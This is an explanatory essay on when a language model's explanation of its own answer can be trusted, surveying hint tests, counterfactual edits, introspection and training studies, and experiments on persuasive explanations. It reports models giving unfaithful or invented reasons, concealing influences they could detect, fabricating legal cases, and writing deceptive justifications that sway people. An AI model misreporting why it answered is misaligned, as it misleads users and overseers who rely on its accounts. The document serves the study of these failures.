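# When to trust a language model's explanation of its own answer

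## What a model's explanation is, and three things a reader can trust about it

A self-explanation is text in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gives reasons for its own answer. Models often do this without being asked. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models graduate economics problems. When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, 58% of responses included one. People use these explanations to decide whether to accept an answer, to learn a subject, to contest a decision that a model made about them, or to audit the system.

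A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Language modelling has centred on predicting words from their context since the 1980s, according to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025). A present-day model learns how to compute its probabilities during training, rather than from rules written by programmers. It performs billions of computations for every word, and its developers do not understand most of them, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

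When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the same loop runs again, with the answer and the question now part of the text. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, describes generating an explanation as "simply another execution of the language model". The new run may draw on whatever produced the earlier answer, but nothing guarantees that it does, as Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?*. A model can also construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt does not remove this problem, but it can change the answer. In Akimitsu's exam, asking for an explanation raised the share of correct answers by about six percentage points.

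Sarkar's title is stronger than the evidence now supports. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe their internal features. A model generally learned to describe its own features better than a different model did, even a more capable one. The evidence is less clear for models without special training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Claude models with "at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ran a related test on four models with publicly available weights. The models often mistook a manipulated prompt for direct tampering with their internal states, and the researchers concluded that the evidence so far does not establish self-monitoring. A user who asks an assistant "why?" should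 therefore not assume that the reply is based on the model observing its own internal states.

### The kinds of explanation a user may see

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes as it works on a question, before it answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives an example about apples: John gives 2 to Jane, 5 − 2 = 3, therefore John has 3 left. The model computes its answer from text that includes the trace, so the trace can influence the answer. Users of the largest commercial models rarely see the trace. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models return it in full, but its hosted models do not, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

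Instead of the trace, the hosted models show a reasoning summary, which is a shortened rewriting of it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for software developers, shows a summary for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It mentions Euclid's algorithm, then gives three lines of division and the result, 21. A second model writes Anthropic's summaries. Readers therefore depend on the trace to reflect the computation and on the summary to reflect the trace, and they cannot inspect either step.

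An after-the-fact, or post-hoc, explanation is one that a model gives once its answer is fixed. For example, when a user asks Claude how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation cannot have influenced the answer, so at best it correctly describes what did.

The last kind is an explanation written by another model. For example, an experimenter might give a second model a news claim and a first model's verdict that the claim is false, then ask it to justify the verdict. Many experiments use these explanations in place of self-explanations because they are easy to control. Such experiments can show how people respond to reasons, but not whether a model reports its own workings.

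### Three objects of trust

Suppose Marta, a self-employed translator, asks a tax assistant whether she can deduct the cost of the room she works in at home. The assistant answers no and gives two reasons: her country's law excludes rooms that also serve a private purpose, and her room has a guest bed in it. Marta can trust that the answer is correct, meaning that the law does deny her the deduction. She can trust that the stated reasons are true and support the answer: the rule exists, the bed is there, and the rule applies to her room. Or she can trust that the stated reasons produced the answer, meaning that the model answered no because of the bed.

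All three may hold. But suppose the file Marta uploaded contains an old note from a former accountant, "home office: not deductible". The model rejects the deduction whenever the note is in the file, whether or not there is a bed in the room, and allows it if the note is removed. The answer is still right and the reason is still true, but the note produced the rejection. Marta loses nothing on this year's return, but next year she may move the bed out, expect a different answer because of the explanation, and get the same rejection.

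Or suppose the assistant gives a false reason, that self-employed people may never deduct a room at home. The refusal is still correct because the room has a bed in it, which the explanation doesn't mention. Marta files a correct return but learns a false rule, which will cost her money once the bed is gone. The false rule may well have produced the refusal, if training left the model with a garbled version of the law. In that case, this explanation would be more useful than the true one to a developer looking for faults.

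The answer can also be wrong. Suppose the law makes an exception for people who have no other place of work, and Marta has none. Every sentence of the original explanation is still true, and the model may have followed exactly that reasoning, but those reasons are not enough to justify the refusal. In the worst case, the rule is made up, the refusal is wrong, and the real cause is the accountant's note, yet the explanation reads just as smoothly.

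Language models sometimes give false reasons for correct answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 ended in the correct answer, but 24 of these, about one in six, contained a false step. Some of these errors may have been harmless, since the team recorded the first false claim in each solution rather than the most damaging one. Small models do much worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning in 50 to 69% of correct answers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, though it measured flaws differently.

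Akimitsu's exam shows that a model's answer is often wrong even when it follows from the stated reasons. A separate model graded each response on several points. When the prompt asked for an explanation and the problem contained no distracting material, 62% of the final answers were correct and 86% followed from the written reasoning. So at least 23% of the responses gave a wrong answer that followed from the stated reasons, and a reader who checked the logic but not the premises would have accepted all of them.

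True reasons that did not produce the answer are harder to catch than false ones, because the text contains no error. For example, carrying the 1 is a valid way to add 36 and 59, but Anthropic's researchers found that Claude reached 95 differently, using two parallel paths to estimate the rough size of the sum and work out its last digit. Their tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, so the finding is strong evidence for this sum but little evidence about longer problems. Eftekharizadeh tested a situation similar to Marta's note by adding a sentence before each question that credited a wrong option to an expert. Small models then chose that option far more often and seldom mentioned the sentence in their explanations.

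The third object matters when someone needs to predict the assistant's later answers. Reasons that did not produce Marta's refusal do not help a tax office predict how the assistant will treat the next thousand taxpayers. For Marta's own return, though, the argument in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) is sound. It holds that people who ask for an explanation want reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense, and that they are wrong to demand a report on the mechanism, since humans cannot inspect the workings of their own brains either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this comparison from psychology. It describes 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused them.

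### Whether users trust it, and whether they should

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful or true. It is checkable if the reader can test its steps with the knowledge, time and tools at hand, so an accountant may be able to check the same text that Marta cannot. Appropriate reliance means that people accept the AI's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, or whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision.

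Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as the willingness of users to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. A survey can measure that willingness, but whether users should believe the conclusions depends on the conclusions themselves. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reader accepts 64 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. When explanations are added, the reader accepts 76 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 72 to 94, but appropriate reliance, meaning right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected, rises only from 76 to 78. Sarkar describes a real case in which lawyers sincerely trusted ChatGPT without good grounds. They filed a brief in New York with court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and one of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT, which replied that it was real.

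What a reader needs to be able to trust changes with the purpose, and so does the circle of people who can test it.

| Purpose | What has to hold | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to accept an answer | The answer is correct | Readers who can check the steps or look the answer up elsewhere |
| Learning | The reasons are true and support the answer | Teachers and experts; learners only in part |
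| Appealing a decision | The stated reasons produced the decision; their truth is what the appeal disputes | The person affected can test the facts of the case; testing what produced the decision takes access to the system |
| Auditing or debugging | The stated reasons produced the answer | People who can rerun the model on altered inputs or examine its internals |

Someone who only has to make a decision uses the reasons to check the answer, and a faster check would work as well. A learner has more difficulty, because judging whether the reasons are true takes the knowledge they came for. Someone appealing a decision may gain nothing by refuting a reason that played no part in it. Marta could prove that the bed is gone and still be refused if the note remains in her file.

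### Useful without being faithful?

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) describes self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and yet potentially highly actionable. The paper calls an explanation actionable if it helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action.

They attribute the explanations' plausibility to training, which rewards coherent and helpful text, and to models' tendency to agree with their users. They also warn that plausibility depends on who is judging, since a layperson may be convinced by technical vocabulary when a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. They doubt the explanations' faithfulness for three reasons. First, following Sarkar, they hold that models lack access to the processes behind their outputs, which is a stronger claim than Li and colleagues' results support.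 Second, asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain. Third, flattery, bias and invention can all produce coherent but misleading rationales. Since they also find the usual tests of faithfulness unsuitable for language models, "questionably" is the right word for their view, and they do not claim to have shown that the explanations are unfaithful.

They propose using self-explanations to put the output of more technical explanation methods into plain words, to support human decisions, and to bring several viewpoints into a group's deliberation. In their medical example, the model lists the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor makes the diagnosis.

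The paper adds the condition that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". A page later, it advises readers to treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate and not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. Taken literally, these statements conflict. If an explanation is an argument, its worth depends on whether it is true and supports the conclusion, not on how the model came to write it. For example, a doctor who reads that a blood value points to a heart attack can check the claim against the lab report and her own medical knowledge. Sarkar is more consistent. He wants assistants to display a disclaimer that the text does not describe the model's behaviour, and then to offer arguments for and against the answer to help users think for themselves.

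A narrower version of the condition is defensible, because a selection of true arguments can still mislead. If the accountant's note caused the refusal, the assistant's text might list every true point against Marta's deduction and omit the exception in her favour. A tax adviser would notice the omission, but Marta would not, and she would in effect be relying on the model's judgement while believing that she had weighed the arguments herself. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the note, giving her reason to be wary. The full condition holds for audits and for contesting automated decisions, which the paper also lists as uses.

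Whether an unfaithful explanation is safe to use depends on its purpose and on how much of it the reader can check. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested none of their proposals. Their case for decision support assumes that readers weigh the arguments they are given, and only experiments with readers can show how often people do that rather than simply accept the arguments.

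## Whether the explanation reports what produced the answer

Researchers can seldom compare a model's explanation with the computation that produced its answer, but Anthropic's researchers did so when Claude added 36 and 59. Claude said it had carried the 1. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but the explanation was unfaithful because Claude had reached 95 by two parallel paths.

Tools for inspecting a model's internals do not yet settle everyday questions about why it behaved as it did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 conversations with another model and asked it to judge whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. Opus did no better when it could also use one of three tools that turn internal activity into readable descriptions. One of these tools produces ordinary sentences, but for the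 edits that did change the behaviour, they stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

Researchers therefore usually test faithfulness without looking inside the model. They change the input, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with the explanation. They treat something as a cause if the answer would have been different without it. In that sense, the accountant's note caused Marta's refusal.

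Tests that change the input can show which parts of it an answer depended on, but not how the model got from the input to the answer. In the addition example, a tester might replace 59 with 52 so that there is nothing to carry. The sum would change to 88 whether the model used the school method or Claude's two paths. As long as both methods give correct sums, no choice of numbers will distinguish them.

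### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful explanation has to mention the hint. If the model would have chosen B anyway, a faithful explanation should not credit the hint. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) scores both requirements by the correlation between whether the hint changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. A model scores zero if it mentions every hint or never mentions one.

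Turpin and colleagues made this design well known in 2023. They showed that models interpret the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach a conclusion that seems fixed in advance, according to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before they answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in the early findings, models generally rationalised their choices without mentioning the bias, and when they used a planted hint, they acknowledged it in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Reasoning models did better than other models, though, according to *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025).

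Hints still influence recent models. Hase and Potts wrote twelve hints and tested them on general-knowledge questions with two options. Six of the hints changed 35% of the answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the other six changed 16%.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether two models could report what had influenced their answers. They took posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly and added the user's own opinion to each one. After the model had answered, they asked it whether its answer would change if the opinion were removed. For each model, the opinion had decided the answer in 150 cases and made no difference in another 150. Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B answered no almost every time, so their replies did little to distinguish the two kinds of case. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same conversations, distinguished them better than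 either model did. It identified 67% of the decisive cases for the small model and 32% for the large one, with few false alarms.

The score also depends on what counts as admitting a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the models that grade each trace count it as admitting the hint only if the hint was a reason for choosing the answer. A trace that mentions the hint and then dismisses it doesn't count, so counting every mention would raise the score.

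Hint tests are also becoming harder to run, because they need models that fall for hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that susceptibility to hints disappears as models improve, so researchers can learn little about the best models from these tests. Researchers often restrict hint tests to questions that the model answers wrongly, but Karvonen and colleagues had to build their test set differently because Qwen3.5-397B so rarely gave a consistently wrong answer on the general-knowledge questions.

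### Changing what the explanation names

A tester can also remove the cause that the explanation names and see whether the answer changes. This works for causes that nobody planted. In an example from Doi and colleagues, a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative and names "hate" as the most important word. The tester blanks out "hate" and asks again in a new session. If the model still answers "negative", the explanation fails the test.

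Doi and colleagues ran this test on tweets with two older, fairly small models, and only 12% and 13% of the explanations passed. They also blanked out every word in turn to find the one with the most influence on each answer, and even that word changed the answer in only 34% and 30% of cases. The explanations therefore passed a bit more than a third as often as was possible with one word. Many tweets presumably express their mood several times over, so removing any single word doesn't change the answer. Marta's refusal could work the same way. If the bed and the note were each enough for the assistant to refuse, removing either one would change nothing, and an explanation that named the bed would fail the test even though the bed mattered.

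Running more experiments on an answer gives clearer evidence of what produced it. Karvonen and colleagues describe how the model Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake once in 30 responses. The error rate was about 57% with "upper" and "lower" and about 20% with "range" and "offset". The parameter names had caused the mistake, which was more frequent when they more strongly suggested the limits of a range.

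An investigating model designed these experiments, typically 5 to 15 for each puzzling behaviour, at a cost of one or two dollars. The researchers expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as facts. They also tried the procedure on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the models' written reasoning.

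Self-explanations also do poorly in entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) reports relatively weak faithfulness, and limited agreement between the features that models called important and the changes they said would reverse their answer. Dedicated explanation methods were substantially more reliable but needed much more computation. In some settings, the self-explanations were less faithful when the answer was wrong.

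### Predicting the model's next answer

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues. They reason that a faithful explanation reveals the criteria behind an answer, so it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose a model decides that one patient has heart disease and that another, who differs only in age, does not. An observer who had read a faithful explanation of the first answer would have expected the difference in age to change the answer.

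Researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions and explained its answers. Six sets of questions came from real records, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether an employee will soon leave, and a seventh consisted of dilemmas for a self-driving car. The researchers paired each question with a similar one, which differed in at most two features if the question came from records. There were 7,000 pairs. Five other language models served as predictors. A predictor saw the original question, the tested model's answer and the new question, and guessed how the tested model would answer the new one, once without the explanation and once with it.

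The simple gain is the predictors' accuracy with explanations minus their accuracy without them. Since a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, the researchers divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is one third. A normalised gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative value means they made the predictions less accurate.

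Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, after subtracting any correct predictions that they made wrong. The conclusion was the same when reasoning traces replaced the explanations written for users. Very small models gave worse explanations, but size made no clear difference among commercial models.

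Mayne and colleagues also checked how much of the remaining error came from models answering inconsistently. A predictor that always knew a model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual gains were 36% and 35%, so inconsistency explains only a minor part of the shortfall.

However, an explanation can be helpful without coming from self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each self-explanation with one by another model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations were better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the families, the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of what the predictors learned was apparently a sensible criterion that any capable model could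 have suggested for that answer. The researchers count the small remainder as evidence of self-knowledge. Some of it may come from models consulting their own reasoning traces, although the Gemma models, which write none, also had a small advantage.

These averages don't show whether any single explanation can be trusted. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not actively intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men, though nothing in its first explanation suggested that it would.

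The subject also made a difference, with an average normalised gain of 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas. A clinic that uses a model for diabetes screening could therefore learn something from the model's explanations about how it assesses patients in general. But the clinic could not conclude that the reasons given for one patient produced the model's answer, because a prediction based on an explanation can be correct even if the stated reason played no part.

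Human readers gain much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on 50 yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but at other times they distracted participants. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

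In the same study, explanations improved strong language models' predictions by about 15 points and weak models' by about 30. Part of the difference from people may be due to scoring, since the models could decline to guess, which seems to have lowered their results without explanations. But on the questions that people also answered, a model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues found therefore show that the explanations they tested contain usable information, but not that a person would extract it.

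### Whether models can observe their own processing

Sarkar and Herrewijnen et al. deny that models have access to their own processing. Whether they are right depends on whether models have what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people know they feel without watching their own behaviour.

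A correct self-report does not prove that a model can observe its own workings in a way outsiders cannot. One model, after writing a sentence, correctly reported its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. This looked like introspection, but later work found that the model was relying on cues in the sentence that any reader could have used. The same problem applies to explanations of answers, because an outsider can often guess a likely reason too.

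The strongest evidence for privileged access comes from experiments that alter a model's internal state directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity that represents a known concept into a model's computation. The model sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept. Some models could also distinguish text they had written from text the researcher had added to their responses. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites two behavioural experiments. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In the other, models fine-tuned to take risks could describe that tendency when asked.

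However, Singh and colleagues re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so the task did not require access to those states. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar result, in which models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

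The most direct conflict is between Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues. Both teams trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanation with planted hints, but Karvonen and colleagues found none with a broad range of natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model needs far more training data before the effect appears in such a varied task.

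At most, the favourable evidence shows that a model can notice an artificially inserted concept. This is much less than knowing why it refused a tax deduction, and no experiment has shown that models can reliably identify the reasons for such decisions without special training.

Self-reports can also follow suggestions in the prompt. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt. At each step, the models rated their strain from 1 to 7. They could use a tool described as clearing internal buffers and restoring equilibrium, but it did nothing. After they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect or none. In two of the four models,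 the drop persisted even when the instructions told them to ignore language like the first tool's description.

These were ratings of strain, not reasons for an answer, and Szeider acknowledges that the tool's description may have changed an internal state that the models then reported correctly. Either way, the ratings reflected the wording of the prompt more than progress on the task, so a developer who relied on them would have mistakenly inferred an improvement.

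### Training models to give faithful explanations

If models don't explain themselves faithfully by default, developers can try to train them to. The main obstacle is that nobody has a set of faithful explanations to train them on, so researchers measure what changes a model's answers and train it on the results.

Doi and colleagues trained their models on one-word explanations that named the most influential word. For the larger model, the share of explanations that passed the test on tweets rose from 14% to 26%. Training on explanations that rewrite a sentence to reverse the answer worked better, raising the share from 30% to 60%. Training on one style often improved another. For example, a model that had learned to list important words also got better at rewriting sentences. But only listing words improved reliably on new tasks, and the gains were small. Training on tweets added 7 points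 on a logic task and 4 on sorting news by topic.

Hase and Potts trained a model to state in its reasoning traces when a hint had influenced its answer. A second model read each trace and predicted what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its trace to state the hint's influence and was trained on the new version. Predictions about hints improved by 35 points, on a score that penalises both missed influences and false alarms. Predictions about ordinary variations of the questions improved by only 2 points. Training with hints in favour of an answer did not help with hints against one.

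Cheah and colleagues found that a model can learn to recognize what influenced its answer and still not disclose it. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. If adding the word "secretly" changes its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation should mention the word. The researchers first trained two small models to say whether such an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned this, but they often still wrote in their explanations that the word had made no difference. Rewarding them for mentioning influential words and omitting irrelevant ones worked better. It brought the correlation between influence and mention to 0.54 for one model and 0.40 for the other, where 1 would be perfect. The skill carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to new kinds of influence. When the influence was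 a user's hint, only one of the models showed some improvement, reaching a correlation of 0.18.

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the training labels end up describing an older version of the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the explanations can still match the new behaviour. They trained a model to say how its answer would change without a certain part of the prompt, and used a penalty to keep its other behaviour close to the original. Some behaviour shifted anyway. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for planted hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though all the labels came from the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

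Guo and colleagues also transplanted internal activity from one prompt to another. Transplants that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty partly uses the same computation to answer and to explain. None of these studies comes closer to showing faithfulness in the full sense.

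Karvonen and colleagues have shown the broadest transfer so far. They trained models on tens of thousands of experiments like the one with randomNum, and the models became better at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour, even for planted hints, which the training had not targeted. But the models were only answering yes-or-no questions about edits that someone else had proposed. When they were trained to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. No study has yet shown training that works well in general for free-form explanations, which are the kind users read.

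### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to the usual tests partly because a model can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Studies can address this by running each prompt many times. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt and counted an edit as effective only if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points.

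Sensitivity to wording is harder to handle. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer. When a tester deletes a sentence, the answer may therefore change because of what the sentence meant or merely because the text looks different. Comparing the deletion with harmless edits of similar size helps to distinguish the two. Karvonen and colleagues discard cases where small changes in phrasing alter the output for no apparent reason, such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna. This makes their results cleaner but removes behaviour that users encounter and that would be hard to explain.

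Altered inputs can also be unnatural. A text full of blanks may lead a model to refuse or to fall back on what it learned in training. Models have kept classifying the mood of a text after researchers removed every word that expressed one. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that such behaviour can itself count against an explanation that credits those words. Mayne and colleagues found that an earlier method of altering cases produced medically inconsistent breast cancer records. They use real records instead, an approach that suits data in tables better than open conversation.

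An altered question can also differ too much from the original. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, an observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, and leaving that out is not a flaw in the explanation.

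These objections weaken conclusions about single explanations more than they weaken comparisons. If a model cites a word as the reason for its answer but gives the same answer when that word is removed, the cause may be chance, the new wording or a second sufficient reason. In Mayne and colleagues' study, however, the predictors faced the same questions with and without explanations, so erratic answers made both sets of predictions harder. The average gain from explanations is therefore hard to attribute to these problems, even if its size depends on the questions and predictors chosen.

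Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning the model on an edited prompt, where possible, gives better evidence than any explanation. Explanations would be most valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The only evidence that explanations are reliable on those questions is their accuracy on questions researchers can check, and that accuracy may not carry over.

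## Why explanations convince readers even when the answer is wrong

Most readers never rerun a model on an altered question. They have only the text, so they judge the answer partly by how its explanation reads. This can mislead them, because a language model justifies a wrong answer in the same way as a right one, and often just as smoothly.

### Length and fluency

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can tell from an explanation whether the answer is right. In the experiments, 301 people in the United States read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o, answered trivia questions. The models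 got only 50% to 63% of the questions right because the researchers picked questions across the whole range of the models' confidence.

A model's confidence here means the probability it assigned to its own answer, which participants did not see. To compare this confidence with the participants' estimates, the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often the right answer scored higher on each measure. Guessing would give 50%. The right answer scored higher in 75% to 78% of pairs using the models' confidence, but in only 59% to 60% using the participants' estimates. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On the exam questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

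In a second experiment, some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Participants trusted answers with short explanations more than those with only the phrase, and trusted answers with long explanations most. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, and they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. The phrases also had a strong effect. Participants were more confident in answers that said "I am sure" than in those that said "I am not sure", although the researchers had varied these phrases regardless of the model's real confidence.

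One question was about two carts that stick together when they collide. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but one version of its explanation attributed this to collisions conserving velocity. Collisions actually conserve momentum, but the sentence reads like a physics argument, and only a reader who knows some physics would object.

Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the model's answers. They chose the model's answer in 82% of their responses to the exam questions. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Given what they knew, accepting the model's answer was reasonable. Since they could not check it, they probably relied on the length of the explanation instead.

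### The mere presence of a reason

A 1978 psychology paper by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz described how people can respond to a justification that gives them no information. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used a placebo text to look for the same effect with AI explanations, but their readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people.

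A forecasting program predicted the weekly electricity consumption of a household near Paris. The two models had to estimate which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the program's inputs, how much each input had contributed to the forecast, and the program's usual error. Some prompts also contained an explanation of the forecast, while others contained a placebo, an irrelevant explanation of a different week's forecast.

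| Explanation in the prompt | Correct judgements | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Of another week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The real explanations raised confidence significantly, and the rise from the irrelevant ones just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The effects of the two kinds of text did not differ significantly, so Lukassen and colleagues attribute the rise to the presence of text and not to its content. The evidence for this is weak, because both rises are about a tenth of a point and failing to find a difference does not show that the two texts work equally well. In a related experiment, explanations that put figures into words did not raise confidence significantly more than the figures alone.

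In another of their experiments, the researchers falsified the household's past consumption, which made the forecasts unreliable, and asked the two models whether each forecast was reliable. The models caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation but only 15% with one. The explanations were faithful, because they correctly described how the program had used the false inputs, but they still made bad forecasts look sensible. When the inputs were genuine, the models correctly accepted 95% of the forecasts without an explanation and 98% with one. Explanations apparently made the models more likely to accept a forecast, whether or not it was reliable.

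Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment on people, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They had GPT-3 complete sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", so that it would justify either verdict on a statement. For a false headline claiming that Planned Parenthood had announced an event, GPT-3 supported the verdict "true" with details of a nationwide bus tour.

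In one experiment, 1,192 people in the United States each rated 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. Some also saw an explanation. Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

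The logic of the explanations also affected belief in false headlines. Some explanations did not imply the verdict even if every statement in them was true. These raised belief by 0.35 points less than logically valid ones, so participants were responding to more than the word "because". For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

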